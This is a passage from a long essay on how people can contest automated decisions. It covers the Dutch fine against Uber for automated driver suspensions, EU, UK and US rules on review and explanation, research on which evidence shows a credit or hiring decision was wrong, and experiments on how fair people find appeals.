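The largest test of Article 22 so far also concerns drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The suspected fraud included taking detours to inflate fares and accepting trips with no intention of completing them (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Drivers whose accounts were suspended or closed had no income through Uber.

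The Dutch regulator found no human involvement in Uber's decisions, so it did not have to decide how much would be enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated in the case, cites "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

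Uber disputes this. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the human reviews came after the suspension, they would do little to answer the main charge, because Article 22 concerns how the company made the decision, and a later appeal does not mean that a person took part in it. Later review counts as a safeguard, which matters only if one of the exceptions made the automated decision lawful.

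According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The outcome is hard to predict from the size of the fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that regulators had announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or were still being contested by companies.

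The case is an example of the collective challenge that critics of individual appeals want. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, so none of them had to bring a case alone. The process held Uber to account in Bovens's sense, but the decision came six years after the complaint, and the fine does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the drivers request their data, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action for damages.

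### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would rewrite Article 22, which now gives individuals a right, as a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. Under the current contract exception, a regulator can ask why a bank needs to automate decisions that loan officers made for decades. Under another amendment, the fact that a person could make these decisions would no longer stop the bank from automating them.

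A May compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2026) appears to restore the wording of a right while keeping the change to the contract exception. It also appears to require a company to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and its wording may differ from the May draft. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament's position is due in February. Article 22 remains unchanged until the institutions agree.

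Under the Commission's text, Uber would still have had to show that the suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, and to offer the safeguards. Even so, the case might have looked different, as PPC Land says it would have.

The package could affect appeals more by changing people's right to see their own data. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission would let people request their data only for data protection purposes. A driver building a case for unfair dismissal might then get nothing. The restriction in the Council's May draft looks narrower, since it would let a company refuse a request if the company can show abusive intent, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens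 workers' data rights. The Uber investigation grew out of drivers' attempts to obtain their data.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk AI system and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses under the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

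Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated, such as a refusal by a loan officer who used the score. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation but does not require anyone to reconsider the decision, hear her reply or correct anything, though she can report a breach of the Act to the authority that supervises it. If an officer refused her, she may have a right to know how the score of 0.58 influenced the refusal but no right under EU data protection law to contest it, unless the officer relied on the score so heavily that Article 22 applies. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

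In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

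Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties that the EU postponed, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading people can already use it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the part of the Act that the Commission proposed to delay. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can demand an explanation before then. It seems strange to deny people a right that the legislators did not postpone, but the argument is serious, and only a court can settle it.

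The delay more clearly affects notice. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records that this duty is among those with new dates. So even if Article 86 already applies, an applicant may not know that there is a system to ask about.

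### Complaints against online platforms

EU law gives people more of the steps in an appeal when a platform deletes their post than when a bank refuses them a loan. The Digital Services Act covers decisions to remove or demote content, suspend accounts and stop payments, whether a person or a program made them. The platform must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons that mentions any use of automation and explains how to seek redress.

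The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds to show that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its original decision without undue delay. Article 22 has no similar test and doesn't require a decision to be reversed.

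A user who is still dissatisfied can take the case to an independent dispute body of their choice, certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and usually can't recover its own costs if the user loses. However, the body's decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. The user can still go to court, and regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. Small companies are exempt from these complaint and dispute rules.

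### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The loan applicant would rely on two older federal laws that apply whether or not a bank uses automation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the bank generally has 30 days to tell her of the refusal, and it must state the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose any credit score it relied on, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers. She can ask the credit bureau to correct an error, such as the car loan she had already paid off, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Neither law requires the bank to reconsider its refusal after the bureau corrects the file.

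California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on law firms' summaries, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use it. Afterwards, the worker receives a written notice that names a contact and says she can ask for a description of the data the system used.

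This law applies more widely than Article 22, which no longer applies once a single competent person reviews the decision. It also requires the human check before the decision, while the worker still has a job. But the worker is told about the system only after the decision and, according to SmarterArticles' summary, gets no separate right of appeal. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that required advance notice, objecting that it would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

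Enforcement is much weaker than in Europe. Workers can't sue under the act, and the maximum penalty is 500 dollars per violation. Uber says it removed 126 drivers over ratings in 2021. If an employer unlawfully dismissed that many people, with one violation per worker, the penalties would total at most 63,000 dollars.

App-based drivers and couriers often fall outside employment law, so other rules protect them. Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, bars delivery companies from removing couriers solely because of customer ratings (Legal Newsline). It also requires a written policy on removals. A federal appeals court upheld the ordinance (The Race to the Bottom, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*). In California, Proposition 22, approved by voters in 2020, requires companies to offer drivers an appeals process. An organisation of about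 20,000 app-based workers sued Uber in April 2026, accusing the company of ignoring this requirement (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*).

Colorado has passed the broader Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, but is still writing the rules to implement it. The state's Department of Law issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed later that month. Thornhill mainly objects that naming a category of data does not give anyone grounds for a challenge. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer tells her that it counted four months of relevant experience and required at least twelve, she can check the record, question how the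 employer applied the minimum, or dispute the inference it drew.

Thornhill also proposes that the rules protect people from avoidable harm during a review, and that organisations record at the time what their human reviewers considered. These records would help a regulator tell meaningful human involvement from symbolic involvement, a difference that is otherwise hard to prove from outside the organisation.

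### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions solely by automated means, though tight limits remain where they use sensitive data.

In exchange, the safeguards now apply to every significant decision made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the new Article 22A adds to the statute. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. EU law requires the equivalent safeguards only for decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. A British applicant can therefore no longer argue that the bank should not have automated her decision, but her right to contest it no longer depends on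 the bank's legal basis. That is a reasonable trade for the woman with the receipt for her car loan, but a worse one for people who never learn that a decision took place, because the old prohibition protected them without their having to act.

### The laws side by side

The table leaves out Colorado, whose rules are not final.

| Law | Trigger | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Deadline | Enforcement |
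|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Solely automated decision with significant effects | That automated decisions take place | Logic actually applied | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | One month to respond, up to three if complex | Fines up to 4% of turnover or €20 million; courts |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Logic involved | On request | None in these articles | Fines up to 4% of turnover or £17.5 million; courts |
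| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Separate duty, postponed to December 2027 | System's role and main elements of the decision | None | None | National authorities |
| Digital Services Act | Platform restricts content or an account | With the decision | Specific, including any use of automation | Qualified staff supervise complaints | Six months to complain; outside body normally decides in 90 days | Fines up to 6% of turnover |
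| California SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss | After the decision | Description of data used, on request | Before the decision | Review must come first | Up to 500 dollars per violation; no private suits |
| US credit laws | Refusal of credit | Generally within 30 days | Specific main reasons | None | Bureau normally investigates disputes in 30 days | Regulators; private suits |

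The Digital Services Act comes closest to providing a complete process for challenging a decision, although its out-of-court dispute bodies can't issue binding decisions. The GDPR allows far heavier penalties than the American laws do, but largely lets the company decide how to run the appeal. None of the laws in the table requires an organisation that loses one appeal to look for other people affected by the same error.

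### Is there a right to know how uncertain a decision was?

None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to tell a person how uncertain the decision about her was, though some come close. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but these describe the system as a whole, so a user can't tell whether her own deleted post was a borderline case. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are in instructions for the organisations that use them, so the figure would reach the bank but not the applicant. Under American credit law, she receives a score and its range, but not the cut-off or any margin of error. The bank's own score of 0.58 may not count as a "credit score" if it also draws on information outside her credit report, such as her income.

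The GDPR offers the best argument that people already have a right to learn how uncertain a decision is. It lets people obtain their personal data, a term the Court of Justice reads broadly. In 2017 the court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate because they express an assessment of that candidate. A bank's estimate that an applicant will repay with a probability of 0.58 is also an assessment of her, and so is a note in its records that the estimate might be off by 0.08. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that the information people receive must help them contest decisions. An applicant who doesn't know whether she missed the cut-off by 0.02 or by 0.55 will find it hard to decide whether to contest the decision.

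However, the Court required an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. If the bank never calculated how far off its estimate might be, it has no such calculation to disclose, and the right of access does not oblige it to produce new data. The model's overall error rate is not information about her in particular. The bank could also claim trade secrecy, arguing that applicants who knew the cut-off might try to game it, but it would have to make that case to a regulator or a court.

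Her right to see a number probably depends on which number it is. She has a strong claim to her score of 0.58, and in the SCHUFA case the agency disclosed the score without objecting. The cutoff of 0.60 is not a fact about her, but it is one of the principles the bank applied, and explaining how different her data would have had to be would reveal much the same information. She has a good case for seeing the margin of error if the bank calculates it and uses it to send doubtful cases to an officer, because it is then part of the procedure. If the bank has never calculated one, she has almost no case. The current law therefore gives banks that don't want to discuss the uncertainty in their decisions a reason not to measure it.

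## What evidence shows that a decision was wrong?

The applicant with the receipt for her car loan has an easy case. Most people who think a bank has misjudged them have weaker evidence, such as an explanation that sounds odd or a suspicion that someone just like them got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues ask which kinds of evidence should give a decision-maker reason, based only on its own aims, to reverse a decision. The standard methods of explainable AI, which help people understand what a model does, mostly don't provide such evidence.

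### Three decisions about one applicant

The argument compares three decisions about the same person. In the symbols of the loan example, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, they are:

- the *normatively correct* decision, which matches the truth about her: $d^* = y$
- the *epistemically correct* decision, which matches what her real features warrant: $d(x) = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$, and $0$ otherwise
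- the *actual* decision, which rests on the bank's estimate and its record of her: $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1$ if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, and $0$ otherwise

A refusal is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the decision that the actual outcome would justify ($\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d^*$), and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the decision that an accurate estimate would give ($\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d(x)$). Neither implies the other. If a bank correctly estimates an applicant's repayment probability at 0.58 and refuses her, but she would have repaid, the refusal is only normatively contestable. If it refuses her because it underestimated a true probability of 0.63, but she would have defaulted, the refusal is only epistemically contestable.

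Two weaker claims are about possible applicants whose features lie within some small distance $\epsilon$ of hers. Her decision is *somewhere contestable* if the bank would decide wrongly about at least one of them, and the model is *somewhere inaccurate* if at least one of their scores is wrong. An inaccurate score doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since scores of 0.80 and 0.90 both clear the cut-off.

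| Level | What it means for the refused applicant | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Evidence the model never considered (the closest one can get) |
| Epistemic | Her real features warrant a loan at the bank's own cut-off | Corrected data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The bank would decide wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual explanation or an Anchor, plus a sound intuition |
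| Somewhere inaccurate | The model misestimates her or someone similar | LIME, plus a sound intuition |

An epistemic error in an applicant's case implies a wrong decision among her neighbours, because she counts as one of them, and a wrong decision there implies an inaccurate score. This holds only if the bank recorded her data correctly. A flawless model can still wrongly refuse her if her record lists a debt she doesn't owe. The reverse implications don't hold, which creates a problem for explanations that point to inaccurate scores or to wrong decisions about her neighbours. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so an error in her neighbourhood gives the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

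### Why explanations find errors only in the neighbourhood

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The records were accurate, and patients with asthma did survive more often, because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got more immediate care. But anyone who knows a little medicine can see that asthma itself doesn't protect people, and that it would be dangerous to send these patients home. An explanation helps here because it lets people check what the model relies on against their own intuition. Selbst and Barocas are wary of depending on intuition, because if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert would not have known whether to dismiss the pattern.

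Freiesleben and colleagues grant that the intuition is correct and ask what would follow from it. They pair three kinds of explanation with three rules of thumb.

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the rule that people with nearly identical features should get the same decision. In a test on 1,000 German credit records, one applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. The researchers picked this applicant because no other refused applicant had a closer counterfactual, and they used a decision tree that they had deliberately let overfit (learn quirks of its training data). The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example therefore illustrates the conflict but is weak evidence of how often a competent lender would produce one.

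If the two applicants deserve the same decision and the bank would treat them differently, the bank must be wrong about one of them. This proves the theorem but doesn't show which decision is wrong. The theorem assumes that the rule applies to this pair and that the applicants lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. The rule wouldn't apply to a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old, for example, because they differ in legal capacity.

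An invented model from the same paper shows how the bank can be right about the person who complains. Adapted to a cut-off of 0.60, it goes like this. Suppose the bank looks only at a savings index $x$ between 0 and 1, and the real probability of repaying happens to equal that index, so $p(x) = x$. The bank's model has the relationship badly wrong:

$\hat{p}(x) = 2x$ if $x < 0.5$, and $2 - 2x$ otherwise.

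An applicant with a savings index of 0.29 scores 0.58, and the bank refuses her. It explains that an index of 0.31 would have been enough, because that gives a score of 0.62. She objects that a difference of 0.02 in the index can't separate a good borrower from a bad one, and she has found a real fault in the model. But the true probabilities of repayment are 0.29 and 0.31, so by its own standard the bank should refuse both applicants. Its mistake is accepting the one with an index of 0.31. If the bank corrected the model, it would refuse this woman again, with a score of 0.29.

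LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many made-up variations of a person's file and fits a simple formula, $g(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k$, to the resulting scores. Each weight $w_k$ estimates how strongly, and in which direction, one input affects the score near that person's case. For the German applicant above, the weight on the requested amount was positive (0.0614), which suggests that the model treated similar applicants as safer borrowers when they asked for more money. This conflicts with the rule that a larger loan, other things equal, shouldn't raise the chance of repayment.

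The researchers can derive from such a conflict only that some score nearby is inaccurate, and only under several assumptions. The rule must hold, the inputs must vary independently in the made-up files, and all those files must lie within $\epsilon$ of hers. The formula must also fit the model closely enough that its average squared error is below the variance of $w_k x_k$. Otherwise the odd weight may reflect a poor fit rather than a fault in the model. Even a perfect fit may not reveal a wrong decision. In the savings model, scores fall as savings rise above 0.5, which is absurd, but at a cut-off of 0.50 every applicant with an index between 0.5 and 0.7 would correctly get the loan.

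Anchors, the third method, looks for a rule that is sufficient for the decision, meaning that nearly all similar files that satisfy it get the same result. For one German refusal, the rule combined the state of the applicant's current account with a loan term above 31 months, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who satisfied it. Someone might object that certain savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. Suppose 95% of the nearby files that satisfy an anchor are refused, and 12% of all nearby files satisfy both the anchor and a valid rule for approval. At most 5% of all nearby files can satisfy the anchor and still be approved, so the bank must be wrongly refusing at least 7%. The theorem requires the overlap between the two rules to be larger than the anchor's rate of exceptions.

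The limit on Anchors is less strict than the paper suggests, because its counterexample uses a person whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. If a rule justified approving everyone who satisfied it, and the applicant satisfied it, then refusing her would be epistemically wrong, and she wouldn't need an anchor to prove it. But she would have difficulty finding a rule without exceptions. A bank could justify refusing someone with a high salary, for example, by pointing to large debts or an unstable work history.

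### Do explanations enable people to contest?

These results are in tension with much of the literature. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, note that both design and policy frameworks describe explainability as what enables contestability. Moreira and colleagues include this link in their formal definition, which requires explanations to let each stakeholder take some available action to challenge a decision. The bank's remark about the savings index of 0.31 could meet that requirement, since the applicant used it to complain. But the theorems concern whether her challenge should succeed, which the requirement doesn't address.

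Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about explanations, but for a different reason, even though they ask only for information good enough to trigger a review. A single refusal has many true counterfactuals, and nobody can say in advance which one the applicant needs. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers' software screened out of low-skill work after personality tests. It would help him to learn that he would have got an interview with a better test result, but not that he would have got one with a PhD, though this may be equally true. A company can choose which counterfactual to send, so one that wants to avoid trouble can send one that doesn't help the applicant.

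The number of explanations an applicant might need grows fast with the number of characteristics that an employer must not use. These characteristics have to be tested in combination as well as separately, because a model could treat white applicants no better than others, and men no better than women, and still favour white men. With $n$ characteristics, each switched to one alternative, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to test, or 7 for three characteristics and 63 for six.

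Explanations are weak evidence that a prediction was inaccurate, but the right counterfactual can be strong evidence that it relied on something forbidden, such as race. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is a statement about this applicant, not her neighbours. It doesn't show that the employer's prediction was inaccurate, but it doesn't need to, because her complaint is that race made a difference at all. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

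Counterfactual explanations can also lead a person to better evidence. Selbst and Barocas point out that the original proposal for these explanations contained only one example of someone using them to contest a decision, and it involved inaccurate or missing data. The explanation helped the person find the error in the data, which gave them something to contest.

### When the data are wrong

Deleting the repaid car loan raises the applicant's score from 0.58 to 0.64. Suppose the bank's software had also recorded missed payments on the loan because she stopped paying once it was repaid. Deleting those as well raises her score to 0.66.

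Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal was epistemically wrong if she can show that her real features are $x$ and not $\tilde{x}$, and the model's decision changes when the bank enters the real ones. The theorem assumes that the model decides correctly, $\hat{d} = d$, which looks like a strong assumption in a dispute about an error. The bank can't easily reject it, though, because it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. The proof also needs less than the theorem assumes, since the model only has to be right about people with her corrected file, however bad it is at deciding about everyone else.

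Under this argument, the bank must follow its model's output, whether or not the model is good. If an applicant in the savings example proved that her index was 0.31 and not 0.29, the bank's refusal would become an approval, although her real chance of repaying is 0.31. The bank would have to lend to her or admit that the model is faulty.

Many errors don't change the decision. An out-of-date address might move her score from 0.58 to 0.59, and the bank would still refuse her. To find out which errors would change the decision, she needs *what-if access*, where the bank lets her submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the scores. She also needs to see her file, because applicants usually know only what they entered themselves. The bank may have added duplicate entries from her credit history, or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Huang and Grote think the bank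 should ask applicants to confirm their records and then rerun the model. This takes less work than any explanation, and it doesn't depend on the bank happening to mention the incorrect input.

Stewart's more detailed proposal for what-if access would give a refused person 30 days to request it and then up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. The person would see scores, confidence intervals and percentiles, but not the model's internal workings. In Stewart's example, a hiring system with a cut-off of 0.60 scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

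The loan applicant's query can prove an error because she enters something true about herself, so the new score is the one she should have had. Maria uses the same tool, but she really did graduate in 1991, so changing the year doesn't establish that 0.71 is her correct score. Her query does suggest that the system penalises age, and Stewart would make the employer justify the difference.

Selbst and Barocas warn that interactive tools may placate people more than they inform them. Someone who tries a few inputs tends to infer a simple rule that a complex model doesn't follow. This is a worry for Maria, who has to generalise from her queries, but not for the woman with the receipt, who needs only the result for her own file with every error removed.

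### When the model never had the evidence

Suppose instead that everything in the file is correct. The applicant has a temporary job that ends in two months, and 58% of people with her features repay. She also has a signed contract for a permanent job, which the bank never asked about. Freiesleben and colleagues call the contract *overruling evidence*. New facts $e$ overrule the decision if $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ and $P(Y=1 \mid x, e)$ fall on different sides of the cut-off.

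In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with identical files, 58 would repay. Twenty of the 100 hold a signed contract, and 16 of those 20 would repay, compared with 42 of the other 80. The woman with the contract therefore has a 0.80 probability of repaying. The bank's refusal was right for applicants with her file as a whole, but wrong for those who also had a contract.

Bayes' rule determines how strong such evidence has to be. The odds of repayment after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as common the evidence is among people who repay as among people who default. Her odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the cut-off corresponds to odds of 1.5, so evidence only 9% more common among repayers would put her above it. The applicant who scored 0.05 would need evidence 28.5 times as common among repayers.

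The case for taking new evidence into account rests on the principle, stated by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, that beliefs should depend on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem. If the bank's estimates are the best possible ones, both with and without the new evidence, then using the evidence will not increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This is guaranteed only if the bank approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.50. If the cut-off is instead 0.60, and 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.62, the bank approves them all and makes 38 wrong decisions. Suppose new evidence then splits them into 50 people at 0.58 and 50 at 0.66. The bank now refuses the first group, 29 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 17 of whom default, so it makes 46 wrong decisions. But if it gains 1 per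 repaid loan and loses 1.5 per default, its profit rises from 5 to 7.5. At a cut-off of 0.60, the theorem therefore holds if each error is weighted by its cost, which is what matters to the bank.

The assumption about best possible estimates is harder to satisfy, because a bank has no model for every document that a customer might bring in. The paper acknowledges that the roles then reverse, and the applicant has to explain why a job contract raises her chances enough, which usually ends in a negotiation. Applicants also choose what to send. They will include job contracts and leave out redundancy notices, so a bank that took each document at face value would gradually approve too many people.

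Overruling evidence is the closest anyone can get to the truth about a person at the time of a decision. How close depends on the kind of fact in dispute. A student accused of cheating either cheated or didn't, and her drafts and version history can nearly settle the question. Whether a borrower will repay is a fact about the future. A loan applicant whose whole record suggests she won't repay might later win the lottery and repay in full, but no evidence available at the time of the decision could overturn the refusal.

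Huang and Grote use a case that is relevant here to illustrate a model that generalises badly. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his body tends to hold too much iron. He knows from the explanation that this fact is relevant, and raising it should get him a review. It refutes the apparent reason for the prediction but may not justify reversing it, because he may still face the same risk: thalassaemia often causes anaemia, which is itself tiring.

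### Cost, secrecy and opposed interests

A bank might object that providing this evidence is expensive, because someone has to read the job contracts, and that it would expose the bank's model, because outsiders who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it. Freiesleben and colleagues answer both objections by arguing that the right to contest is close to meaningless without such evidence, and that if a decision-maker can't support people in contesting its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. This argument counts against a bank that automates to save money and then says it can't afford appeals. But going back to loan officers would also cost money, and borrowers would probably pay part of it.

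According to Stewart, Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit reports, which is 4% of the people who use credit, and each costs 5 to 10 dollars to handle. That makes 40 to 80 million dollars a year nationally. The comparison is fair for repaid debts and other errors of record, but it probably understates the cost of overruling evidence, because that takes judgement.

The usual way to protect a model's secrecy is to limit how many queries a person can make. Stewart's limit of 50 would cover a standard set of tests, which takes 10 to 15 queries, and leave some for a person to test her own suspicions. Huang and Grote accept that a limit is needed to protect the model and the personal data behind it, but they regret it because each lost query makes a person less likely to find what she needs. They would add case workers who know the model and the law and can suggest what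 to ask. This could help people like Behm, who knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote concede that case workers would raise the cost again, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

Some critics also see a double standard, since nobody can run 50 experiments on a loan officer. Stewart replies that a lawyer can question a loan officer under oath but not a model, so testing has to replace cross-examination.

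The scheme's most serious difficulty is that it assumes both sides want the same thing. A bank wants borrowers who repay, and the applicant is trying to show that she is one. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that in many real disputes the two sides' interests conflict, and they leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. The applicant with the receipt shares only some of the bank's interests. Lending to someone with a score of 0.66 is good business, so the bank has good reason to correct her file. It has much less reason to reveal that its software lists every loan repaid early as still open, because other applicants it refused could then bring claims. Stewart also worries that a company could make its model behave well only during tests, as carmakers did with emissions, and proposes unannounced audits by regulators.

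### Complaints that this evidence cannot support

All of this evidence shows only whether a decision fits the decision-maker's own principles, so it can't help an applicant who disputes the cut-off itself. It also can't help a student who thinks her school should not punish the use of AI at all, because she disputes the school's goal.

An accurate prediction can also reflect past injustice. Suppose lenders charged the residents of one district higher interest for years, and more of them defaulted as a result. The real probability of repayment, $p(x)$, is then lower for people from that district. If a bank refuses them using correct data and a good model, its decisions are epistemically correct, and an applicant from the district could check her whole file without finding an error. Removing the district from the model may not help, because other inputs, such as the school she attended, can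 act as proxies for it. She would have to argue that the bank should not hold the effects of past treatment against her.

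## How do people judge different kinds of appeal?

An applicant whose refusal was correct by the bank's own standard should lose her appeal, but she may still care whether anyone read it. *Procedural fairness* is the fairness of how a decision was made, regardless of its result. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people's willingness to cooperate with an authority depends heavily on it, so organisations have a practical reason to offer appeals that people consider fair. Since 2020, several experiments have tested which kinds of appeal achieve this for automated decisions. Two of the earlier ones appear to contradict each other.

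### Having an appeal and using one

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on contesting social media moderation. They compared several forms of appeal with a baseline that offered none, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy users found the decisions and how much control they felt they had. No form of appeal improved any of these ratings over the baseline. The users' written appeals suggest one reason. Besides the decision itself, users objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, and reviewing one post again can't resolve these broader objections.

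Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a different result from 267 people who read about a loan. In every version of the story, a bank had rejected an applicant called Kim. The researchers varied four things, which made 24 versions, and each person read one:

- Kim received no explanation, or learned how much each piece of information had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
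- The system worked alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which the system's confidence was low.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and add information for the same system to reassess, or could ask a new person to decide afresh using the original information.
- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Being able to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the variation in them, after adjusting for the other factors. Explanations raised ratings of *informational fairness*, or how fair people find the information they are given, and accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings after the same adjustment. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. The employee's checks made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if the checks had no effect as if they had one. These results didn't vary noticeably with the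 purpose of the loan, though a sample of this size could easily miss a small difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues studied people contesting a decision, while Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment asked people to judge a process that offered an appeal to somebody else. Nobody in the loan experiment wrote an objection, waited for an answer or read a reply. An unused appeal takes no effort from the reader and might help. The refused applicant in the loan case might be pleased to read that she can appeal, but much less pleased a month later, after uploading her receipt to a web form and getting a two-sentence reply.

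The questionnaires also differed. Yurrita and colleagues measured procedural fairness by averaging seven answers, including one about whether a decision can be corrected. An appeal raises that answer almost by definition, and had by far its largest effect there. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person decided. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30 respectively. So although people found the process fairer with an appeal, they did not think it gave Kim much voice or influence. These ratings are closer to the 2020 result about control than the study's headline findings are.

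I would not put the whole disagreement down to the difference between using an appeal and reading about one.

The studies also looked at different kinds of organisation, and people may expect less of a social media company they know than of a fictional bank. Neither study asked the same people before and after an appeal, which would be the direct way to find out.

### What people want from a reviewer

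Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked which kind of review people would choose after an algorithm made an important decision about them, in this case refusing a loan. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between options with different features, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. When they had to trade these off, they gave more weight to the type of review and its speed than to who carried it out.

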